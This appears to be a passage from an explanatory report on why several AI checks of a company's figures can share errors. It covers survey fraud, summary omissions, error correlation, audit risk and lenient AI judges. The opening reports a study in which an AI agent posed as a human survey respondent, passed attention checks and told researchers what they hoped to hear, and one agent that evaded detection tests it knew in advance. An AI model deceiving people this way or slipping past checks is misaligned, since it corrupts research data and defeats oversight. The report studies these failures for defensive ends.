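AI-generated answers can also enter a survey without the researcher's knowledge. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that posed as a human respondent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions survey firms use to catch careless people and simple bots. The agent could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it, which would make a survey a particularly misleading cross-check.

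Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates distinct risks. One of them works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covered a study that found little infiltration so far. Two of that study's authors also work for Prolific. A geographer who was not involved in the study called it rigorous but added that the wider problem includes coordinated fraud by people.

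*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement. The researchers first tried their detection tests on people who took the survey in person, 2.4% of whom failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a panel that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's defenders therefore seem to be right about Prolific, at least for fully automated respondents, but not about every platform. The suspect answers also leaned in one direction. Respondents on the platform with the highest failure rate rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the suspect answers.

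One agent escaped detection because its designer knew the tests in advance. It cost $6.23 per completed survey, and each survey paid $1, so running it to earn survey fees would lose money. But $6.23 is very little to someone who wants outside data to support a $50 million sales figure.

### What a summary leaves out

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can omit a condition needed to preserve the meaning even when the source supports every sentence in it, and that the omission gives a reader nothing to look up. For example, "Distributors took delivery of $50 million of equipment" is true, but misleading only because it omits "some of which they may return."

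Some of the best recent data on error rates comes from medicine, where a transcript of the consultation shows what the notes should contain. *One note in three* (2026) examined three commercial AI scribes, which write a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reports that 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures involved missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. Anyone who knew that the consultation was by telephone could catch that mistake, but someone who reads only the note can't tell that an allergy is missing.

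Fox and colleagues then tested whether an AI judge, a second model that reads both the transcript and the note, can find what is missing from the note. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with an accurate version and a version containing one error, and measured how often the judge gave the flawed version a lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was something removed. Rewording the instructions or letting several judges vote did not make detection of omissions good enough to use.

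Changing the task helped more. The AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which gave it something definite to search for. The better of two versions still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. People may not have the same weakness, since doctors in an earlier experiment that the paper cites caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors.

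Deciding what counts as an omission also takes judgement. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that ranks possible omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians independently reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries, and they both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of them. However, at least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates, while both confirmed only 71.

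Financial summaries can go wrong in the same way. In an example from *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), an AI summary of a Lockheed Martin earnings call presented the Golden Dome missile-defence project as a main source of new growth, although nobody could yet put a figure on it. The summary also left out a warning about older helicopter and missile programmes. Another AI model made a neutral investment decision from the full source and a positive one from the summary. This single example doesn't establish how often summaries change decisions. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reported a survey in which 26% of executives said AI errors had reached the board or outside audiences.

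The board of the kitchen equipment company could use the fact-listing method. Before reading the summary, someone lists what it should mention, such as return rights, provisional figures and failed checks. The list has to come from the contracts and other original documents. None of the three papers that the summarising agent read mentions returns, so the board would find nothing missing if it compared the summary with those papers.

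### Models from different companies with common ancestors

The map records which model carried out each AI step, but models with different brand names may still be related. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. They filter the text differently and add their own material, but much of it still overlaps. If thousands of web pages state that a company records a sale when it ships the goods, and few mention return rights, models from several companies could all learn this oversimplified rule even if no developer copied from another.

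Distillation connects models more directly. A developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. In 2023, Stanford researchers created Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. A map that listed these versions only as "Llama" and "Qwen" would show two separate origins and omit their common teacher, R1.

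A student model does not inherit every mistake its teacher makes. In mathematics, a developer can check the teacher's answers automatically and throw out the wrong ones. No comparable automatic test can show whether a paragraph about a distributor's contract is right, so a consistent misreading is more likely to reach the student. Distillation can also happen by accident, because developers train new models on web text, which now includes a lot of AI-written text.

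The shared errors that Zerhoudi measured across four model families are consistent with common ancestry but don't prove it. All six simulators had the same unusual task, to answer as a random citizen of some country, which may itself push models towards the same mistakes.

### What to ask a data vendor

A buyer can usually learn more about the vendor's own processing than about the AI models the vendor uses. This table lists the answers a buyer can reasonably expect, but vendors differ.

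| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Which rows did someone observe, and which did a model estimate? | Available if the vendor marks each row |
| Does the model use our announcements or filings? | The vendor knows and should say |
| What was your estimate the day before our announcement? | Available if the vendor keeps old versions |
| Which AI model labelled the records? | The vendor knows but may refuse to say |
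| Who supplied the underlying data? | Often confidential |
| What text did the AI model learn from, and did it have a teacher? | The vendor probably doesn't know, unless it trained the model |
| Did survey respondents use AI? | At best an estimate |

The vendor's estimate from the day before the company's announcement is probably the most revealing, and the vendor can provide it without disclosing trade secrets. Suppose the vendor's model put sales at $46.8 million before the announcement and $49.6 million a week later. The first figure would have been a warning, but the second agrees with the company's report because it followed the report. A buyer can run a similar test on other companies that later corrected their published sales. If the vendor's estimates matched the wrong numbers until the correction and then moved with it, the vendor was following the companies' published figures rather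 than observing their sales.

Assurances about survey respondents deserve particular caution because an identity check can establish who signed up for a survey, but not who or what wrote the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* notes that Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". In its pilot study, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, nor does it contradict the low rate of automated agents that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific, since their tests may miss people who get help from a chatbot.

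If the vendor cannot or will not answer, the buyer should mark that step "unknown" on the map rather than leave it blank. Treating every unknown as a meeting point would rule out nearly all AI checks, since almost nobody except a model's developers knows exactly what it was trained on. A workable compromise is to judge each unknown by what the AI did at that step. If it only copied invoice totals into a table, the buyer can compare a sample with the invoices, and the model's origins matter little. If it decided whether a contract allowed returns, the buyer should assume that it could have made the same mistake as the reporting agent until someone has read some of the contracts.

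## Calculating what agreement between checks proves

A provenance map shows where a report and its checks draw on the same source, but not how much confidence the board should lose as a result. The likelihood ratio measures that, as it did for the single checker that inherited half of all errors. Most boards see several checks, but there is a limit to how far additional passes can make up for the weakness of each one. That limit can be derived in a few lines.

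### Why more passes stop helping

Suppose k AI agents check the sales figure and all of them pass it. If the figure is false, there is a probability c that every agent inherits the error, in which case they all pass it. Otherwise, each agent passes it only if it makes an independent mistake, which has probability f, so the probability that all k agents pass it is f^k.

P(all k pass, given that the figure is false) = c + (1 − c) × f^k

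Each extra agent shrinks the second term, but the total never falls below c. If the figure is true, the chance that all k agents pass it can't be more than 1, so

likelihood ratio of k passes ≤ 1 / c

If the agents share 20% of errors, c is 0.2 and the limit is 5. A board that starts 80% sure, at odds of 4 to 1, can't get past 20 to 1, or about 95%, however many agents agree. To reach 99%, it would need a ratio of about 25, so the agents could share no more than about 4% of errors.

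Independent checks have no such limit. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the standard result that their likelihood ratios multiply, so a few decent checks can make a board almost certain. The table compares the two cases for agents like the earlier reconciling agent, which passes 95% of true figures and, when it doesn't inherit the error, 10% of false ones. The board again starts out 80% confident in the figure.

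| Agents that all pass the figure | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Confidence | Likelihood ratio, 20% of errors shared | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 97% | 3.4 | 93.1% |
| 2 | 90 | 99.7% | 4.3 | 94.6% |
| 3 | 857 | 99.97% | 4.3 | 94.5% |
| 10 | About 6 billion | Almost 100% | 3.0 | 92.3% |

When agents share errors, ten passes are weaker evidence than two that a figure is true. Each agent wrongly rejects 5% of true figures, so if those false alarms are independent, all ten agents pass a true figure only 60% of the time. They pass an inherited error every time, so a long run of passes begins to suggest a shared error.

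Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed that a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. At a few biased line-ups, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else, they assumed witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1 line-up in 100 is biased, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only 1 in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three. The paper connects this to an ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn him.

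*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) derives a similar floor for AI auditors, using a reliability engineering model of how one cause can disable several safety devices at once. It concludes that one auditor with unrelated errors can be better than any number of auditors that share components with the system under audit. In the sales example, a single independent agent likewise has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, nearly twice the limit of 5 for agents that share 20% of errors. If the board adds it to two of the related agents and all three pass the figure, the ratio is about 41 and the board's confidence rises to 99.4%.

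Agents that share no data, rules or model may still not be fully independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. A badly drafted returns clause, for example, might mislead two unrelated models and a human lawyer.

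### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

The limit of 1/c treats a shared error as all or nothing. In practice, someone might know how often each of two checkers errs and how strongly their errors are correlated. They could then calculate the rate of false agreement, which is the share of false claims that both checkers accept.

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of false claims that the two checkers accept. Give each checker a score of 1 for every false claim it accepts and 0 for every one it rejects. If the errors were independent, both checkers would score 1 on a share p1p2 of the claims. The covariance of the scores is the actual rate of false agreement minus this amount. The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both scores, which are √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)). Rearranging gives

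false agreement = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Suppose each checker accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, that share is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%. Out of 1,000 false claims, each checker accepts 100, and the number that both accept rises from 10 to 46. The second checker therefore repeats nearly half of the first one's mistakes, and disagreement exposes 54 of those 100 mistakes instead of 90.

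*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate accuracy from independence. A buyer who looks only for a different kind of checker may end up with a less accurate one. Suppose the company replaces its second checker with one from another developer. The correlation drops from 0.4 to 0.1, but the new checker accepts 30% of false claims. False agreement is then 0.03 + 0.1 × √(0.09 × 0.21), or about 4.4%, only slightly below the original 4.6%.

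Someone who knows the error rates but not the correlation can still set limits:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p1, p2)

The upper limit holds because two checkers can't both accept more false claims than the stricter one accepts alone. The lower limit is above zero only for very poor checkers, whose rates of accepting false claims add up to more than 100%. If one accepts 70% of false claims and the other 60%, both must accept at least 30% of them. With rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would lead both checkers to accept 0.5% of false claims, but the limits allow anything from zero to 5%. So if a vendor publishes only its tool's accuracy, a buyer can't tell how often the tool would accept the same false claims as the first checker.

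The same limits affect how to read a correlation. Two checkers with different error rates can't have a correlation of 1, since one of them makes mistakes that the other doesn't. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.69. At that value, the weaker checker repeats every mistake the better one makes, even though 0.69 can look like partial independence. For this reason, Gorbett and colleagues also report each correlation as a fraction of the highest value the error rates allow.

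### How many independent checks a group is worth

A board that averages ten AI estimates of sales can't assume that their errors mostly cancel, because the estimates may share the same errors. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview ten people from one household, who tend to resemble each other more than ten strangers do. Their solution gives the effective number of checks, which is the number of independent checks that would provide as much information as the correlated ones.

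Suppose the errors of k estimates all have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average adds up k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides the sum by k²:

variance of the average error = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n independent estimates, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of checks = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

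As k grows, the equivalent number of independent checks approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.4, two checks are worth about 1.4 independent ones, five are worth 1.9, ten are worth 2.2, and no number is worth more than 2.5. Going from ten checks to a hundred adds the equivalent of only about 0.3 of an independent check.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. Averaging their answers still reduces random noise, which Arbuzov assumes is independent, to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The panel's answers are therefore much steadier than one evaluator's but almost as biased, so someone who judges the panel by its steadiness will trust it too much.

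The effective number works well for averages but can mislead a board that waits for every checker to pass a claim. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, three checkers might each accept 100 of 1,000 false claims, with each pair sharing 46. If every pair shares the same 46, all three checkers accept those 46 false claims. But if each pair shares a completely different 46, no false claim gets past all three. The correlation is 0.4 and the effective number is 1.7 in both cases. Yet a unanimous pass has a likelihood ratio of at most about 22 in the first case and proves the claim true in the second.

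ρ can be calculated from c. If agents share 20% of errors and pass 10% of the remaining false figures, Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula gives a correlation of 0.64, so the effective number can't exceed 1.6. Calculating c from ρ is less safe, because a measured correlation gives only the largest c that could have produced it. A board that relies on unanimous passes should therefore ask how often all of its checkers accepted the same false claim in a test. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls such unanimous mistakes the shared-error floor.

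### The audit risk formula

Auditors have their own formula for combining checks, which uses three risks defined in the PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010). Inherent risk is how prone an account is to an important error before any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls will miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures will miss it.

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

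Suppose a company's sales account has a 50% chance of containing an important error. The company checks the account with a reconciling agent that misses 20% of errors, and the auditor's AI tool missed 10% in a trial. The audit risk appears to be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%.

But the 10% might come from a trial in which the developer planted errors in old accounts. In the audit, the tool has to find the errors that the reconciling agent missed. If the two run on related models, the tool might miss 60% of those, which makes the risk 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 6%. Out of 1,000 such accounts, 500 contain an error and 100 of these get past the control. The tool then misses 60 of them instead of the 10 the auditor expected.

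We can check these numbers against the limits on false agreement. If the tool missed only 10% of all 500 errors, it would miss 50. Even if all 50 were among the control's 100 failures, detection would fail in 50% of those 100 cases and the audit risk would be 5%. So a detection failure rate of 60% is possible only if the tool does worse on this company's errors than it did in the trial.

The formula also gives the chance that an error exists and goes undetected, which is lower than the chance of an error in an account that has passed. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, objected that auditors give their opinion after finding no errors, so they should calculate the risk among the accounts that pass. If every sound account passes, the expected result is 10 errors among the 510 accounts that pass, or 2%. With related models, it is 60 errors among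 560, or 10.7%.

Accountants have argued for decades about whether multiplying the risks is legitimate. In *Modeling External Auditors' Evaluations of Audit Risk*, Buckless (1989) traces the idea to a 1973 American standard, which combined reliance on controls with the reliability of the auditor's tests. A 1981 standard restated it in terms of risk, and a 1983 standard added inherent risk. Critics objected that the risks affect each other. In an example Buckless repeats from Cushing and Loebbecke, weak controls also raise inherent risk, because employees are more tempted to commit fraud when they are less likely to get caught.

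The usual defence is that the definitions already allow for dependence between the checks. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, splits detection risk into one part for analytical procedures and one for detailed tests. It defines each part as the chance of missing an error that the earlier checks have missed. Multiplying is then correct however strongly the checks depend on each other, provided that the auditor uses the 60% and not the 10%. Buckless describes the components as "independent by definition", and the appendix itself refers to "these independent risks". This wording could easily mislead an auditor into taking each number from a separate trial.

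The miss rate assumed for analytical procedures can decide whether anyone looks at the documents. In the appendix's example, the auditor accepts a 5% audit risk and sets inherent risk at its maximum of 100%. If controls miss 10% of errors and analytical procedures miss 30% of what remains, the product is 3%, and the planned detailed test may not be necessary. If the analytical procedures rely on a model related to the control and actually miss 60%, the product is 6%, above the 5% limit.

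Human auditors seem to handle some of this dependence reasonably well. In *Journal of Accountancy*'s *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler explain that the model gives proper results only if auditors assess each risk in light of the others. For example, identical controls should get a higher control risk at a company more prone to errors. They found that auditors based later assessments on earlier ones, as the model requires. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases, and found that the participants' ratings of inherent risk and control risk rose and fell together.

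Much of this debate was about inherent risk and control risk, which both depend on the company. An auditor who notices that the managers are aggressive can raise the estimates of both. Errors shared by the company's reconciling agent and the auditor's own tool instead affect control risk and detection risk, and the company's behaviour would not reveal them. The auditor would need to know how often the tool misses errors that the agent also misses.

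### Why comparing outputs cannot reveal a shared error

All these calculations need a number for the shared errors, whether it is c, ρ or the 60%. The company can't find this number by running the checkers on its own records and measuring how often they agree, although that would be the easiest method. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026), a study of AI models that read company loan terms, gives a short proof of this.

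Write each checker's output as the truth, plus the error that all the checkers share, plus an individual error:

output A = truth + shared error + A's individual error

output B = truth + shared error + B's individual error

Subtracting one from the other leaves

output A − output B = A's individual error − B's individual error

The true value and the shared error both cancel, so the gap between two outputs depends only on their individual errors. Here is the sales example, in millions of dollars, next to a case in which the report was correct.

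| | True sales | Shared error | Report | Vendor's individual error | Vendor's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable stock counted as sold | 46 | +4 | 50 | −0.4 | 49.6 | 0.4 |
| Report correct | 50 | 0 | 50 | −0.4 | 49.6 | 0.4 |

The board sees the same report, estimate and gap in both cases. The proof also works for yes-or-no answers if an error flips the answer. For example, if two models check whether a contract allows returns, a shared error flips both answers, so they still match.

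Agreement can still raise the board's confidence because it makes individual errors less likely, and those may be most of the errors. The likelihood ratio of up to 5 in the first example came entirely from this effect. But that ratio depended on c being 0.2, and no amount of agreement could have shown whether c was 0.2 or 0.02.

Gun's proof covers statistics based on differences between outputs. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend the argument to the outputs themselves, which in their paper are the scores that AI judges give to pieces of text. Suppose all the judges give three reports scores of 7, 5 and 3. The reports might deserve those scores, or all three might deserve a 5, with the judges overrating the first by 2 points and underrating the third by 2. The average error is zero either way, so knowing that the judges are right on average doesn't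 help. In general, adding any amount to a report's true quality and subtracting the same amount from the judges' shared error leaves every score unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the scores can't identify the shared error without further assumptions or an external anchor, meaning evidence about the truth that doesn't share the judges' errors.

More sophisticated statistics don't avoid the problem. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for matches expected by chance. Suppose two agents sort 1,000 contracts, each marks 200 as returnable, and they disagree on 40. Kappa is 0.875. If a new rule then makes both agents mark the same 50 extra contracts, kappa rises to 0.893, whether those 50 marks are all correct or all wrong.

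Statisticians also use latent-class models, which estimate each checker's error rate from the pattern of agreement when nobody knows the right answers. The best-known version, by Dawid and Skene, assumes that the checkers' errors are independent of each other given the true answer. This assumption excludes the shared errors that the board is worried about. If every checker makes the same error, the model treats it as the truth, as Gun points out.

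Disagreement can still be a sign of shared errors if shared and unshared errors tend to occur on the same hard cases, as they did with Zerhoudi's survey simulators. But Zerhoudi could discover this only by comparing the simulators with surveys of real people.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Logic can partly make up for the missing outside knowledge. For example, 61 can't be both smaller and larger than 72, so a model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to find some shared errors without knowing any of the right answers.

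One method is to write pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, and ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, both must have accepted the false one. The share of pairs where this happens is the consistency floor. The rate of false agreement can't be lower than this, but it can be higher.

In the authors' example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, they also accept the true claim, which is a visible contradiction, so the floor on false agreement is 6%. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, which the authors call a shared flip. Without the right answers, a shared flip looks the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

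Suppose the models get the other 90 pairs right. An observer then sees 6 contradictions and 94 pairs in which two consistent models agree, and can't tell which 4 of the 94 are bad. The observer also can't put a useful upper limit on the number of bad pairs. If the true and false claims were swapped in the 90 pairs that the models got right, every answer would stay the same, but the models would be wrong about all 94. From the answers alone, the observer can conclude only that false agreement is between 6% and 100%.

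The floor is therefore least useful for the models a company would most like to use. Developers can train a model to answer opposite questions consistently, which removes contradictions but not necessarily mistakes. In tests on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the floor accounted for 71–98% of the false agreement between the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a tendency to answer yes, and adjusting for it lowered the range to 30–78%. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on both claims of each pair. For these probes, the floor accounted for only 5–39% of the false agreement on three of the four datasets.

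An auditor of the kitchen equipment company could ask two models whether the statement "the distributor may return unsold ovens" is true, and then ask the same about "the distributor may not return unsold ovens". This would catch models that accept any statement, but not two models that have both missed the returns clause. Those models would consistently reject the first statement and accept the second, so the $4 million would stay in the accounts.

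The statements also have to be real opposites. If the contract allows returns for 90 days and forbids them afterwards, a model might reasonably accept both statements, and the auditor would count a shared error that neither model had made. Adding a date to both statements would fix this, but only someone who had read the contract would know to do it.

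## Measuring how often AI models make the same mistakes

Comparing models' outputs alone can't show how many errors the models share, so someone has to supply the right answers. These usually come from a labelled sample, a set of questions that people have already answered without help from the models being tested. For the kitchen equipment company, this could be 1,000 old contracts that lawyers have sorted by whether they allow returns. Researchers have run similar tests with exam questions, product listings and students' programs. The error correlations they measured can replace the invented ones in the earlier examples.

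### Counting shared errors when the answers are known

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 40 of the questions, and on 24 of those they choose the same wrong option. The table compares them with two equally accurate models whose errors are independent.

| | Models A and B | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 840 | 810 |
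| Both wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 24 | About 3 |
| Total agreement | 86.4% | 81.3% |

The two pairs differ by only 5 percentage points in total agreement, but A and B give the same wrong answer about seven times as often as the other pair. Accurate models agree mainly because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Agreement of 85% between two such models would therefore be barely above chance.

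The error correlation avoids this problem because it is based on how often both models are wrong on the same question. For A and B it is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.33. But it doesn't depend on whether they give the same wrong answer. Another measure is how often their answers match on the questions that both got wrong. For A and B that is 24 out of 40, or 60%, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among three wrong options. This measure doesn't reflect how many questions both models got wrong.

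Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA to cover both. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

expected agreement = accuracy of A × accuracy of B + (error rate of A × error rate of B) / (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For A and B, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. CAPA is therefore 0.051 / 0.187, or 0.27. Independent models would score 0. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model is split 51 to 49 between two options and another is split 49 to 51, they count as nearly alike even though their top choices differ.

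The sample has to contain enough errors, which is harder to get with accurate models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the effective number of checks stabilised after about 200 labelled items. But Kohli's models got about a third of the items wrong, so each would make between 56 and 71 errors on 200 items. A checker that is wrong 3% of the time would make only about six, too few to show much about which errors it shares with other models.

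Someone should also read the apparent shared errors, because a mistake in the answer key can make matching correct answers look like shared errors. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu examined six science problems on which four models had all given the same answer and been marked wrong. Two of the six answers were correct, but the automatic grader had rejected their wording.

### How much models' errors overlap

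The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), analysed 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

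Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company on Helm, where raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation was associated with 5.5 points more agreement on errors. The most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two, so a provenance map would probably have listed them as unrelated.

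Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models on two benchmarks, comparing each model only with similarly accurate ones from other developers. Their preliminary analysis found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is weak support for the idea that good models make the same mistakes because they fail only on hard questions, where one wrong option is especially tempting. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the earlier worry about a shared training target but doesn't prove it.

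Kohli tested nine models from seven families on a task closer to checking a report. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already given an answer, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% under independence.

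The effective number stayed between about 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sets of sentences and on a task where the models chose the better of two AI answers. Rewording the instructions barely changed it, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

People did better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten answers per item from the pool of 100, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. The comparison also favours people because the majority of the same 100 people decided what counted as correct. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading was treated as the correct answer, and a model that read the sentence correctly was marked wrong. The true gap between people and models may therefore be smaller.

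The highest correlation comes from a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If three forecasters all give an event a sensible 30% chance and it happens, they all record an error of −0.7. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from the unpredictability of events rather than from shared mistakes. A clearer sign of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

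### Judges that approve wrong answers

In many AI cross-checks, one model reads another's output and decides whether to accept it. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same 14 then judged all the feedback. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

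A pass from such a judge has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3, which would raise a board's confidence from 80% to at most 84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge at catching errors, accepted 46.5% of the invalid feedback and 83.8% of the valid feedback. That gives a ratio of 1.8, which would raise the board's confidence from 80% to 88%.

A judge like this can still score high on accuracy. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary from the National University of Singapore group behind the study, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". A buyer should therefore ask a vendor what share of wrong outputs its checker catches.

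Adding judges didn't fix this. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges voted against raised that share to 30.9%, but also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Under that rule, valid feedback is still only 1.4 times as likely to pass as invalid feedback, though invalid feedback is about seven times as likely to be rejected.

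Weak judges can accept many of the same false claims even if they aren't especially similar. If two judges each accept 75% of false claims, at least 50% of false claims must be accepted by both, and the figure would be about 56% if their errors were independent. Finding a judge that makes different mistakes would help little until the judges also reject more false claims. Judges may do better on questions with one definite answer than on feedback on students' code, which has many acceptable forms.

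Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to science and other academic questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

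Kim and colleagues show that when an AI judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it accepts wrong answers it would have given and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones. A company that tried several reporting agents and kept the one its checker passed most often could choose the agent whose mistakes the checker shares.

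### Whether mixing model families helps

An obvious remedy is to use a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. They compared the models using probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, rather than the models' written answers.

| Type of probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
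|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the error correlation with both types of probe, but false agreement barely changed, and it rose slightly with the logistic probes. False agreement also depends on the models' individual error rates, and by its formula, a drop of this size in the correlation would lower it by only about one percentage point. False agreement varied much more between particular pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

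Two of the families in this comparison contained only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, mixed pairs had about one point less false agreement than same-family pairs using the mass-mean probes, and no advantage using the logistic ones. The one-point difference was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that had it, so an agent that works through a contract before answering might behave differently.

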